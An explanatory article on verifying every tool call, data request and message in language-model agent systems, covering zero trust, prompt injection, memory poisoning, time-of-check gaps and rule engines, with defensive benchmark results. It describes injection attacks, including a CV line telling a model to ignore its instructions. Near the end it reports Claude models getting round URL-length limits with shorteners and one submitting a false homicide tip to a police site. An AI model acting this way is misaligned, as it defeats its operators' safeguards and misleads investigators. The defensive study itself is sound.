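# Verifying every tool call, data request and message in language-model agent systems, and the limits of formal verification for model outputs

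## What does it mean to verify every request in an agent system?

A language-model agent is a language model (a program trained to predict and produce text) that repeatedly calls tools and uses the results to choose its next step. The model only produces output, and ordinary software runs the tools. The software gives the model the user's instruction and a list of available tools. The model then returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is structured output containing a tool's name and arguments. If it returns a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes much the same cycle and notes that it may repeat several times within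 one task.

Many systems use more than one model. *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys the security of such systems on cars, roadside units and other devices far from the data centre. Designers may arrange the models in a line, in a star around a coordinator, or in a tree. In a self-driving car, one model can process the sensor data, a second plan the route and a third control the vehicle. The models exchange plain language or structured data, and in some systems they also share a memory.

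Agent systems produce three kinds of request: tool calls, data requests and messages between models. Suppose a small company uses one agent to read its mail and another to pay its invoices. The payments agent makes a tool call when it outputs a call to the bank's transfer function, with an account number and the amount of 400 euros. It makes a data request when it looks up a supplier's address in the supplier database. The mail agent sends a message when it tells the payments agent that invoice 118 is approved and due. The categories overlap a little, since an agent usually fetches data through a tool call. But a transfer changes something in the world, while data requests and messages add new text to a model's input, which is where most problems start.

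### Prompt injection and how it spreads

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that a model reads, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line of text in a CV that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, it has treated part of the CV as a command instead of as data to score.

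Older software had a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers fixed that by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. No equivalent fix exists for language models. A model receives one stream of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one, and nothing in that process marks some tokens as instructions and others as data. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to prefer its user's instructions or by putting markers around untrusted text. David C still thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix this weakness, and advises designers to rely more on safeguards that are not language models and that limit what the system can do.

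In a system with several agents, one successful injection can spread from agent to agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes how coordinating agents hand out instructions that the agents below them carry out without checking them independently. An attacker who has subverted one agent can have it write further malicious instructions into its normal output, which the next agent reads and obeys. In one experiment in that survey, a single doctored image given to one agent was passed along until it had subverted more than a million others. Encrypting the channel between agents doesn't stop this attack, because the subverted agent sends the malicious instructions itself.

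*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) names three conditions for this kind of spread: agents pass messages, they share assumptions about whom to trust, and nothing validates what passes between them. The system can't work without message passing, so designers can only change the trust assumptions and add the missing checks. This is why security people turned to the existing idea of verifying every request.

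### Zero trust

Zero trust is the security principle that no component should be trusted because of its position in the system, so each request has to be checked on its own merits. The standard account is *Zero Trust Architecture*, NIST Special Publication 800-207 (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020). Companies used to rely on a firewall to keep outsiders out, and anyone inside could reach a great deal. Attackers who got past the firewall could move from machine to machine with little to stop them. Rose and colleagues compare this arrangement to an airport, where everyone past the security checkpoint is considered safe and can move around the boarding area. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each protected resource, so the area beyond it is smaller.

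The mechanism has separate parts for deciding and for acting:

1. A person or program asks for a resource, such as a database. The request arrives at a policy enforcement point, which stands between the requester and the resource.
2. The enforcement point forwards the request to the policy engine.
3. The policy engine compares the request with the policy (the set of rules that says which requests are permitted) and with what it knows about the requester's identity, device and perhaps past behaviour. It then grants or denies access.
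4. A policy administrator turns the decision into commands, and the enforcement point opens the connection or keeps it shut.

The publication's definition of zero trust refers to "per-request access decisions", but its third tenet grants access "on a per-session basis" and allows trust to have been evaluated only "sometime recently". That is sensible for an employee who opens a database in the morning. It is much less suitable for an agent, which can read a poisoned document between two tool calls and start following an attacker's instructions.

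The publication also deals mainly with who may reach what. It says an enterprise should observe all its network traffic but may be unable to inspect the content of every packet. A gate built to the 2020 design could deny the mail agent access to the bank without reading any of the messages it sends to other agents.

Work on applying the principle to agents is unfinished. Booth and colleagues included how zero trust could govern what agents may do among their questions for public comment. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) proposes checking identity and permission at every hop between agents and at every tool call, with a new, short-lived credential for each. It reports that agents currently often identify themselves with fixed passwords, and that their calls to other agents and tools don't include any record of the user they are acting for.

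### The demand in full

Liu and colleagues go further than Red Hat. Under the heading of explicit verification, they ask that every data access, tool invocation and message between models be rigorously validated before it takes effect. They also say that each user input and model output should be "verified through formal verification". Formal verification normally means proving mathematically that a formally described object meets a specification, an exact statement in a formal language of what counts as correct or permitted. They cite no source for this proposal, and the passage does not say what anyone would prove about an input or an output.

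Their own framework, however, checks model outputs with a component that combines "rule-based constraints, intelligent verification algorithms, and context-aware dynamic assessments". In the driving example, this component checks a planned manoeuvre against safety constraints, regulations and feasibility before the car executes it. These checks are reasonable, but none is described as a proof. The same is true of the techniques the survey offers for building the input and output checks, which include pattern matching for suspicious strings, models trained to spot attacks, reputation scores based on a model's past behaviour, and neural networks that look for unusual communication patterns between agents. One of the filters, which uses GPT-4 to detect attacks, caught 97% of the prompt injections in its test. That is a good result for a detector, but it does not prove that the filter will catch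 every attack.

The survey includes one technique that produces real proofs, a cryptographic method called zkGPT. It lets a model's operator prove that an output is the correct result of running that model, without revealing the model's parameters. This rules out forged or swapped outputs, but not genuine outputs that are wrong or malicious. If a model follows an injected instruction, for example, the computation was still carried out correctly, so the proof is still valid.

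Read charitably, "formal verification" here loosely means careful checking. Taken literally, the demand has two parts, and the second is much harder. The first is to put a gate (a component that allows or blocks a proposed action before it takes effect) in front of every request. This is ordinary engineering, though constant checking has drawbacks. The second is to prove every input and output correct, which would require an exact definition of correctness for each one, and free text seldom has one.

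### Four things called verification

Much of the confusion comes from the word itself, which covers at least four different activities. The 400-euro transfer can illustrate all of them.

Authentication establishes who sent a request. The payments agent signs its request with a secret key, and the bank's software checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature means that the request came from a holder of the key and that nobody altered it on the way. Authorisation establishes whether that sender may do what it asks. The mail agent may have a perfectly valid signature and still have no right to move money, just as the perception model in the car can read the cameras but has no access to the steering. Validation, in the narrow sense, establishes that the request is well formed: the amount is a positive number and the account number has the right length. (Liu and colleagues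 use "validation" more broadly, for more or less any check.)

Each of those checks looks at one request as it arrives. Formal verification is a different sort of activity, because it establishes a fact about a program for every input the program could ever receive. Suppose that the company routes all transfers through this function, which takes a whole number of euros and returns the amount to send:

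```
function pay(amount):
    if amount > 500: return 0
    return amount
```

The specification is that pay(*amount*) ≤ 500 for every whole number *amount*. If *amount* is greater than 500, the second line returns 0. Otherwise, the third line returns *amount*, which is at most 500. This proves that the function never returns more than the cap. Testing could not establish this, because there are infinitely many whole numbers. The proof holds regardless of what the agent has read or who has subverted it, provided that the software sends every transfer through this function.

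The proof covers only the specification. Given the input −200, the function returns −200, which is below the cap but might, depending on the bank's software, take money out of somebody's account. Ten calls of 500 euros are each within the limit, but together they add up to 5,000 euros.

In the worst case for the company, a fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text saying that the supplier has changed banks. The mail agent passes on the new account number, and the payments agent requests a transfer of 400 euros to it. The request has a genuine signature from an agent with permission to pay, its format is correct, and the amount is under a mathematically proved cap. All four kinds of verification succeed, and the fraudster gets the money. Stopping the transfer would require a check that considers where the account number came from, or a phone call to the supplier.

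### Counting a gate's errors

Gates that work by detection let through some requests that break the policy and block some that are permitted. A single figure such as "97% accurate" can hide either kind of error. Suppose a gate handles 10,000 requests, of which 100 break the policy. It catches 97 of those, the same rate as the GPT-4 filter, but it also blocks 2% of the permitted requests, or 198.

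| | Gate blocks | Gate allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 97 | 3 | 100 |
| Permitted requests | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 295 | 9,705 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is the share of violations that the gate lets through, here 3 out of 100, or 3%. Recall is the share it catches, 97%. The false-block rate is the share of permitted requests that the gate stops, 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of blocked requests that were violations, 97 out of 295, or about 33%. About two out of three blocks are therefore mistaken, despite the low error rates, because permitted requests outnumber violations by 99 to 1. If only 10 of the 10,000 requests were violations and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 5%.

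Rose and colleagues expect any zero trust deployment to begin with a "tuning" phase, because the new system will deny requests that it should approve. How long the phase lasts depends partly on how many wrong denials and wrong approvals the organisation will tolerate.

All these rates depend on the rule being checked. The three-line function has miss and false-block rates of zero for the rule that no single transfer may exceed 500 euros. If the rule is instead that no money may go to fraudsters, the function misses every transfer of 500 euros or less to a fraudster.

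A miss rate measured on a fixed set of test attacks is also a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can try again. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds would be 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78%. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures and rephrase. Failed attempts also leave traces, and David C recommends logging failed tool calls to catch an attack while the attacker is still practising.

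## What would have to be checked at each step?

Suppose the small company now divides its invoice work among three models. A reader handles the inbox, a planner decides what to pay, and a payer has access to the bank. The owner has told them to pay supplier invoices that arrive by email. An invoice for 6,000 euros arrives from a paper supplier, and the models deal with it in seven requests:

1. The reader makes a tool call to read the inbox.
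2. The reader sends the planner a message that summarises the invoice. It has fixed fields for the supplier, the amount and the purchase order number, plus a few sentences of free text.
3. The planner requests the supplier's record from the company's database. The record includes the supplier's bank account.
4. The planner requests the purchase order, which shows what the company ordered and at what price.
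5. The planner sends the payer a message ordering the payment.
6. The payer makes the tool call pay(supplier, amount).
7. The payer sends the planner a message confirming that the payment went through.

The pay function takes the account number from the supplier record, so the payer can't choose it. A fraudster who only writes a new account number into an invoice gets nothing. They would have to get the record changed or get onto the supplier list themselves.

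To verify these requests fully, the company would have to answer six questions about each one, or 42 in all. Who sent it? On whose authority was it sent? Is it well formed? Do the rules allow it, given what came before? Where did its content come from? Is the content true and in line with what the user wants? The table shows which questions a program can answer with an exact test, which is one that is never wrong as long as its records are right. "Partly" means that such a test gives some of the answer. The table applies to a company that has issued keys to its agents, recorded who may act for whom, and written down its rules.

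| Request | Sender | Authority | Form | Rules | Origin | Truth and intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read inbox | exact | exact | exact | exact | exact | no |
| 2. Invoice summary | exact | exact | partly | partly | partly | no |
| 3. Supplier record | exact | exact | exact | exact | partly | no |
| 4. Purchase order | exact | exact | exact | exact | partly | no |
| 5. Payment order | exact | exact | partly | partly | partly | no |
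| 6. pay(supplier, amount) | exact | exact | exact | exact | partly | no |
| 7. Confirmation | exact | exact | partly | partly | partly | partly |

Exact tests settle 23 of the 42 answers and part of another 13. Signatures and tokens are used to check the sender and the authority, but Red Hat adds that software must check on every call whether a permission has expired or the owner has withdrawn it. Tool calls and data requests have fixed fields, so a program can check their form and compare their values with the rules. It can do the same for the fixed fields in a message and check who may write to whom, but it can't decide exactly whether a sentence in the free text amounts to "ignore the purchase order".

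Origin gets harder to check once the reader has opened the email. Software can record every document that a model read before it wrote a message, but it can't determine which ones influenced the message. One remedy is to avoid having models write out important values themselves. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a system in which agents pass references to stored values instead of retyping them, so the monitor can trace each argument to the tool call that produced it. A designer can then require, for example, that a recipient's address come from a particular directory lookup. But if somebody has tampered with the directory, the message will go to the wrong address even though the monitor enforces the rule correctly.

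Knowing where a value came from also doesn't show that the user authorised it. The planner could take a valid supplier from the company's own database and still pick the wrong one. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested 50 attacks in which the arguments came from trusted sources but the user had not authorised them. A check of origin alone let all 50 through. Their system, which also compares the arguments with a record of what the user asked for, blocked all 50. A check modelled on an earlier design called CaMeL also blocked all 50, but it rejected 16 of 50 legitimate tasks.

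The last column is nearly empty. A program can compare the payer's confirmation with the bank's records, but no similar check exists for the other requests. Even reading the inbox is only implied by the owner's instruction. The company can allow more checks by writing more rules. For example, once it requires the amount to match the purchase order, a program can test that exactly. But Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, think that people can rarely specify their intent fully in advance, and that seems right for any task much less strictly defined than a payroll run.

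Signing a purchase doesn't stop an attacker from influencing what the agent chooses to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed mandates to secure purchases that agents make. Debi and Zhu (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built a shopping agent on the protocol and planted instructions in what it read, which changed how it ranked products every time. The attack took effect before the purchase was executed, which is the step the protocol protects.

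### Three rules of rising difficulty

The company wants to enforce three rules:

- Rule A: No supplier receives more than 10,000 euros a day.
- Rule B: No bank details go to an unapproved address.
- Rule C: The company pays only genuine invoices.

Rule A is arithmetic. Let *S* be the total that the company has already paid the supplier today, and *a* the new amount. The gate allows the payment if *S* + *a* ≤ 10,000. The payment system in *APEX* (2026) applies the same test to an agent's daily budget. The paper supplier's first invoice passes, since 0 + 6,000 is below the limit, and a second one for 6,000 on the same day doesn't. The test needs only a correct record of past payments and a reliable way to tell suppliers apart. (If the paper supplier has two entries in the database, it can receive 20,000 euros.)

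Rule B requires an exact lookup of the address in a list of approved ones, and a less exact judgment about whether the text contains bank details. A program can search for strings that look like account numbers, but it will miss digits that a model has spelled out as words. The program could instead judge text by its origin and treat everything the planner writes after request 3 as if it contained bank details. This catches the spelled-out digits, but it also blocks a harmless note asking an unapproved address about a delivery date.

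Rule C can't be checked from the company's records alone, because an invoice can match its purchase order and still be for paper that never arrived. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) note that an agent cannot tell from a text alone whether an attacker wrote it. They sorted test tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. In some, the user gives every detail. In others, such as "Pay the bill in bill-december-2023.txt", the user names the action but the file supplies the payee and the amount. In the loosest, the user asks the agent to do whatever a to-do list contains. With no defence in place, a standard attack on GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, succeeded in 87.5% of cases for the loosest tasks, against 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds. An attacker who can pass off a demand as ordinary data doesn't need to write anything that looks like an instruction, so a filter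 that searches for instructions is likely to miss the attack.

People are bad at enforcing Rule C too. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center lists $3 billion in 2025 losses from business email compromise, fraud in which criminals use hacked or imitated email accounts to obtain payments.

### Complete mediation

All of this assumes that every request for a protected resource goes through the gate, a property security engineers call complete mediation. This property depends on the whole system, because if there is even one other path to the resource, requests can take it and avoid the check, however well the gate works.

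The seven requests leave out some paths. The inbox, the database and the bank all return results, and a gate that checks only outgoing requests doesn't check these. The email with the hidden instructions gets in this way. It doesn't help much that the company trusts its mail tool, since a trusted tool can return text that an attacker wrote.

Designers also forget that agents can pass information through shared memory. For example, the reader might save a note that this supplier's invoices need no purchase order. A week later, the planner might find the note while handling another invoice, although the reader never sent it a message about this. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared a guard that filters notes only when an agent retrieves them with one that also checks them when an agent writes, shares or reuses them. On one benchmark, the first guard's average rate of successful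 defence was 65.0%, and the second's was 88.4%. But both guards learned from feedback based on the correct answers, which a real company would not have.

Ordinary files can carry harmful content to an agent, just as its official memory can. One test in *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) asks an agent to check a stack of invoices for fraud. The attacker leaves the user's request alone but plants a file of supposed accounting notes and alters the agent's working instructions to point to it, aiming to make the agent drop correct findings of mismatched bank details. Turning off the official memory doesn't prevent harmful content from spreading through files. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents were given bad goals and could leave them for later agents to pursue. When the memory interface was off, some of them passed the goals on through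 shared files.

Shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, are probably the hardest to check. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tether* that a gate can read the line that starts a script, but the script can open files and network connections that are hard to predict from that line. Hempel and colleagues point out more generally that a gate at the tool interface can check only the actions an agent declares. They put their monitor outside the agent's virtual machine, where tool calls, shell commands and scripts all appear as the same file and network operations. This adds about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to respond. The guarantee still depends on assumptions, including that the machine has no other channel to the outside and that the monitor works correctly.

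A claim of complete mediation should come with a count of the paths. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a gate built into the core of an experimental operating system, beyond the reach of the agent's own program. The first version of the paper claimed that the gate covered 123 paths, or 100% of them. The revised version lists 59 paths and reports that six reach resources without passing the gate. Shared memory between agents is out of scope. The revised claim is weaker but much more useful to anyone who wants to fix the gaps.

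### The gap between checking and acting

Even if a gate checks every request, a check can be out of date by the time the request takes effect. Suppose the planner reads the supplier record and finds nothing unusual. While it spends ten seconds composing its message to the payer, somebody changes the account number in the record, and the money goes to the wrong account. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. It is an old problem in operating systems, but agents make it worse because a model can take several seconds to choose its next step.

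Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, made the first study of it in language-model agents. They took 66 tasks, such as banking and travel bookings, that each needed at least two tool calls. By hand, they found 56 in which an agent reads something and later acts as if it could not have changed. This counts opportunities for an attack, not successful attacks. They then tried three remedies on an agent running GPT-4o:

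- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans barely helped. The number of plans with a gap fell from 55 to 53.
- An automatic detector of risky pairs of tool calls caught 25% of them at best.
- Merging the two calls into a single operation cut the average time between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of completed runs containing a gap fell from 12% to 8%. Most of the benefit came from shortening the gap.

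Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, found the same weakness in agents that operate a web browser. In one test, the user asks for a ticket if it costs $600 or less, and the price rises to $700 while the model is thinking. All ten agents in the study failed at least one type of test. The remedy was to watch the page for changes and check it again immediately before acting. In the agent used to test this remedy, failures fell from 14 out of 14 cases to none, and each step took under 0.05 seconds longer. A warning in the agent's instructions made no measurable difference. The page can still change unnoticed for about 0.13 seconds, since browsers offer no way to check and act in one indivisible step. The extra check can also stop an agent unnecessarily, because many pages change constantly.

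Even Rule A fails if the company ignores this gap. Suppose it runs two copies of the payer, and each receives a 6,000-euro invoice from the paper supplier at the same moment. Both copies look up today's total, find zero and treat 6,000 as allowed, so the supplier receives 12,000 euros. *Token Budgets* (2026) reproduced this failure in an experiment with three workers that shared a spending cap of 60 units and spent 23 each. They spent 69 units in total in each of 30 runs. The overspending stopped when a lock was added so that only one worker at a time could check the total and reserve its share.

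It is hard to know what to do with a reservation when the bank doesn't answer. The payer has reserved 6,000 euros and sent the payment, but has heard nothing after a minute. The gate should release the reservation if the payment failed, but if the payment went through and only the reply is late, releasing it would let the supplier receive too much. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) shows that no waiting time resolves this, because the payer can't tell the two cases apart. The system described by Shivakumar and colleagues charges the allowance before the tool runs and does not refund it if the call fails. This cautious approach upholds Rule A, but a failed payment can block a legitimate one for the rest of the day, unless the bank can confirm that no money moved.

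## How is a single tool call or data request checked against written rules?

When the payer settles the paper supplier's invoice, all it produces is a short piece of text, something like `{"tool": "pay", "supplier": "S-0112", "amount": 6000}`. No money has moved yet. The software around the model then works through these steps:

1. A parser turns the text into a tool name and a set of arguments. If a bracket is missing, the software returns an error and the model tries again.
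2. A schema check compares the arguments with a description of the tool that its programmer wrote.
3. A rule engine compares the call with the policy and looks up whatever the rules need in the company's database.
4. The gate allows the call, blocks it, or escalates it, which means holding it until a person decides.
5. If the gate allows the call, the software runs it and gives the model the result. If the gate blocks it, the model gets a reason instead and can choose another action.

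### Schema checks

The schema for pay() might require the supplier to be "S-" followed by four digits, and the amount to be a number above 0 and at most 10,000. This check needs only the call itself, so it is fast and exact. It would reject the −200 euros that the three-line function with the proven cap accepted. Some model providers can also restrict generation so that the model can only produce text that fits the schema. This prevents formatting errors, but the model still picks the values and can confuse S-0112 with S-0113, since both fit the schema.

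A schema check tests an argument as written, but the effect of the call may depend on what the argument points to. In an example from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company limits the length of URLs in some of its tools for fetching web pages, partly to block injection attacks. Several Claude models got around the limits with free URL shorteners, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. To catch this, the software would have to follow the short link and test the final address.

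### A rule for pay()

The rule engine handles conditions that depend on the company's records. For the invoice company, the rule could be:

```
before pay(supplier, amount):
    if supplier is not on the approved list:       block
    if paid_today(supplier) + amount > 10000:      block
    if no open order matches supplier and amount:  block
    if amount > 5000:                              ask the owner
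    otherwise:                                     allow
```

The engine checks the rules from the top and stops at the first one that applies. The paper supplier is on the list, it has received nothing today, and there is an open purchase order for 6,000 euros. The amount is above 5,000, so the engine sends the owner a question.

The payment software has to close each purchase order after paying it, or the same order will justify another payment the next day. The rule uses only the daily total and the open orders to account for earlier calls, so it can miss harm that builds up over several permitted calls.

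### AgentSpec, Progent and Cedar

The company could write its rule as ordinary code. Rule languages exist so that people other than the programmer can read the rules and software can analyse them.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language made for agents. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The line about large payments would look like this:

```
rule @large_payment
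trigger pay
check amount_above_5000
enforce user_inspection
end
```

A programmer must write the small function behind `amount_above_5000`, which can test anything a program can compute. When the function returns true, the system can ask the user, stop the agent, run a different action, or have a model re-examine the situation. The last option is not exact, because a model is again making the decision.

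In tests by Wang and colleagues, the rules prevented over 90% of unsafe runs by agents that write code and every hazardous action by simulated household robots. Enforcing the rules added milliseconds of delay. The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules, and those for the robots had a precision of about 96% but a recall of only 71%.

Progent (Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the permitted calls by tool name and argument values. A person can write the rules, or a model can draft them for the task at hand and change them as the work proceeds. According to *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), Progent determines whether a change narrows or widens the set of permitted calls by using a solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true together. Suppose somebody raises the limit on pay() from 500 euros to 5,000. The solver looks for a call that the new rule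 permits and the old one forbids, and finds one with an amount of 501. The change therefore gives the agent more power, and a person should probably see it before it takes effect.

Amazon designed Cedar, an open-source language, for access control in general. A Cedar rule covers who is asking, what they want to do and to which resource, along with any context the application supplies:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"payer", action == Action::"pay", resource)
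when { resource.approved && context.amount <= 5000 };
```

Cedar can't look up today's total, so the application has to fetch it and pass it in. Cedar also returns only "allow" or "deny", so the application has to handle asking the owner. A single matching "forbid" rule overrides any number of "permit" rules.

| | What a rule can mention | Response to a violation | Call that no rule covers | Usual author |
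|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | events, plus any condition a programmer has coded | user confirmation, a stop, a substitute action or a second look by a model | allowed | developer or user, sometimes a model |
| Progent | tool names and argument values | an error message, a stop or user confirmation | blocked | developer, or a model for each task |
| Cedar | requester, action, resource, supplied context | denial | blocked | administrator |

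The default for calls that no rule covers probably matters most. AgentSpec allows these calls, so if the company forgets a rule, nobody notices until something goes wrong. Progent and Cedar block them, so the company learns about a missing rule when a legitimate task fails and somebody complains.

### Whose rights apply to a data request?

Data requests go through the same steps, but the designer has to decide whose rights the database should check. Suppose an intern at the company is allowed to see suppliers' names and addresses but not their bank details. The planner handles payments, so its database login can read the bank details. If the intern asks the planner for the paper supplier's account number and the database checks only the planner's login, the intern gets it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad rights uses them on behalf of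 somebody who lacks them.

The remedy is to run each query with the rights of the person the agent is working for, limited further to what the task needs. Without that further limit, a hidden instruction in an email could make an agent working for the owner fetch any of the data, because the owner can see everything. The user's identity should come from the login session, in a signed token that the model can't alter. If the identity is an argument in the tool call, the same email can make the model fill in the owner's name. Red Hat observes that agents' calls often carry no record of the user, which is a serious problem because the database then can't tell whose rights to apply.

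Databases can apply such rights by row and by field. Suppose the intern deals only with suppliers of the Lyon branch. The model can ask for everything:

```
SELECT * FROM suppliers
```

The software in front of the data turns this into:

```
SELECT name, address FROM suppliers WHERE branch = 'Lyon'
```

The WHERE condition is the row limit, and the shortened list of columns is the field limit. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, has both limits built in, though it rejects a query for a forbidden column instead of removing the column from the query. Either way, the bank details never reach the model, so no injected instruction can make it reveal them. The protection ends once data leave the database. If the planner looks up an account number for the owner and saves it in shared memory, the intern may be able to get it from there.

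### Small gates for an airline agent

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, measured how rules on single calls affect an agent's work. They used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a test in which a model serves a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. The agent is given the airline's policy, but the tools don't enforce it. For example, the cancellation tool will cancel any existing booking, even if the policy forbids it. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of the failures left the database in a wrong state without any error message.

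Four gates stand in front of the tools that change bookings. Each gate is a short, deterministic function that takes the tool's name, its arguments and the current database state, and returns "allow" or "reject" with a reason. One gate blocks cancellations that break the rules on fares, timing, insurance or flights already flown. Another blocks wrong baggage updates, a third blocks any change to the number of passengers, and the last blocks changes to records that the agent hasn't read.

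The share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a repeat with 750. The share of tasks that the agent solved on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. Blocking a call can help the agent succeed because the agent can still correct itself after a rejection, whereas a wrongful cancellation can make the task impossible to complete. The agent doesn't always correct itself, and in one task the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five times.

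The gates worked especially well in a task where the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled this correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them in at most 1 of 16. The gates read the facts from the database, so the customer's false information doesn't affect the check.

The gates varied widely in accuracy. In an audit, all 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, but 40 of the baggage gate's 42 blocks were mistakes. Deterministic code doesn't prevent such mistakes, because it repeats its author's error every time. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the gain, but their removal test makes that less clear. Removing this gate from a set of five lowered success by only 2 points, while removing any of the others raised it by 3 to 6.

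GPT-5.2, a far stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same gates, though that test was not repeated. Extra gates brought no improvement on a set of retail tasks where the tools already enforce the rules, so a company that can build a rule into a tool doesn't need a separate gate for it. The gates are designed to let a call through if they crash, which would be wrong for a bank.

### Rules that a solver has checked

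Writing rules by hand for hundreds of tools is slow, and ActGov automates much of the work. A model drafts the rules from tool descriptions and from examples of normal tasks and attacks that succeeded. The rules refer to a fixed set of records rather than to raw text. Each record has a few possible values and covers a fact such as whether the task permits this tool, whether the destination is trusted or where an argument came from.

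The number of possible combinations is finite, so a solver can check the draft before anyone uses it. It searches for a set of records *r* and a decision *v* such that

Policy(*r*, *v*) ∧ ¬Assertion(*r*, *v*)

The solver searches for a situation in which the rules lead to a decision that a safety assertion forbids. For example, the invoice company might assert that no payment may go to a supplier whose name comes only from an email. If the solver finds a counterexample, the model revises the rules. If none exists, the rules satisfy the assertion for every possible combination of records, and an administrator reviews them before deployment.

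This is a real proof, but it doesn't cover the records. Software computes some of them from logs, while a model fills in others, including where an argument came from. If an email causes that model to record falsely that the supplier's name came from the user, the proven rules will permit the payment.

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks require the agent to act on some instructions from outside sources and ignore others. With DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent, attacks succeeded in 24 of 280 cases without a defence and in 2 with ActGov. But ActGov also reduced the share of tasks completed when nobody attacked from 76.7% to 60.0%. On AgentDojo, which has more predictable tasks, no attack succeeded against any of the four models tested with ActGov, and completion fell by between 4 and 14 points. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, Progent completed more AgentDojo tasks than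 ActGov (81.6% against 75.5%), while 0.8% of attacks succeeded. On AgentDyn, Progent completed only 21.7% of tasks.

The rules don't transfer well to unfamiliar work. When Zhang and colleagues applied the rules developed for AgentDojo to AgentDyn, task completion dropped to 10%. No attack succeeded, but that means little when the gate blocks nearly everything.

### A gate with a probability threshold

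Some conditions depend on the conversation, such as whether the customer agreed to a change, and cannot be checked against database records. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a gate that combines code with a second model to check such conditions. Claude Opus 4.6 first compiles the written policy into code that checks the facts in the records, yes/no questions for the rest, and a formula that combines the answers. The airline policy produced 86 questions.

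While the agent is working, a model called Kev answers the questions with probabilities instead of text. An answer counts as "no" only if Kev gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less, so doubtful cases pass. If the code finds a violation or the answers don't satisfy the formula, the agent gets feedback and can revise its call. After two rejections, its next proposal runs unchecked. This prevents a faulty check from blocking a well-behaved agent indefinitely, but it makes JevAct unsuitable as a defence against attackers, because a subverted agent can run a forbidden call after two rejections.

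The first version of the compiled code flagged 11.3% of correct calls on airline tasks held back for testing, partly because it could treat an error message as a customer record. After one round of repairs by the same model, the rate fell to 1.4%.

On the airline tasks, the share solved in all three runs rose for four of six agent models and fell for the other two. On telephone-support tasks, where JevAct also checks whether the agent is giving up too early, it rose for all eight models, by 16.9 points on average. That gain disappeared when a different model played the customer. A smaller test on the airline tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and one run per task, compared the parts of the gate:

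| Setup | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No gate | 50.0% |
| Every change sent back once, without a check | 50.0% |
| Kev's questions only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and questions | 72.0% |

The last two rows differ by only two of the 50 tasks, so most of the benefit seems to come from ordinary code. In a set of 260 labelled calls, Kev's questions caught 32 of the 101 wrong calls, a miss rate of 68%. They also flagged 2 of the 159 correct calls, a false-block rate of about 1%. A different threshold could fix only some of the misses, because 42 of the wrong calls didn't violate any of the questions, which cover the airline's policy but not what the customer asked for.

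### Permitted but wrong

As those 42 calls show, the main weakness of written rules is that a call can be well formed and authorised but still wrong. If a customer wants to cancel Thursday's flight and the agent cancels Tuesday's, the agent breaks no airline rule as long as both bookings are eligible for cancellation.

One case in Anthropic's report had consequences outside a benchmark. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips, it submitted a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page. Search Engine Journal points out that the page didn't describe a suspect. The site marked the tip as spam, and investigators never received it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits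 false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28 and told the police on October 7.

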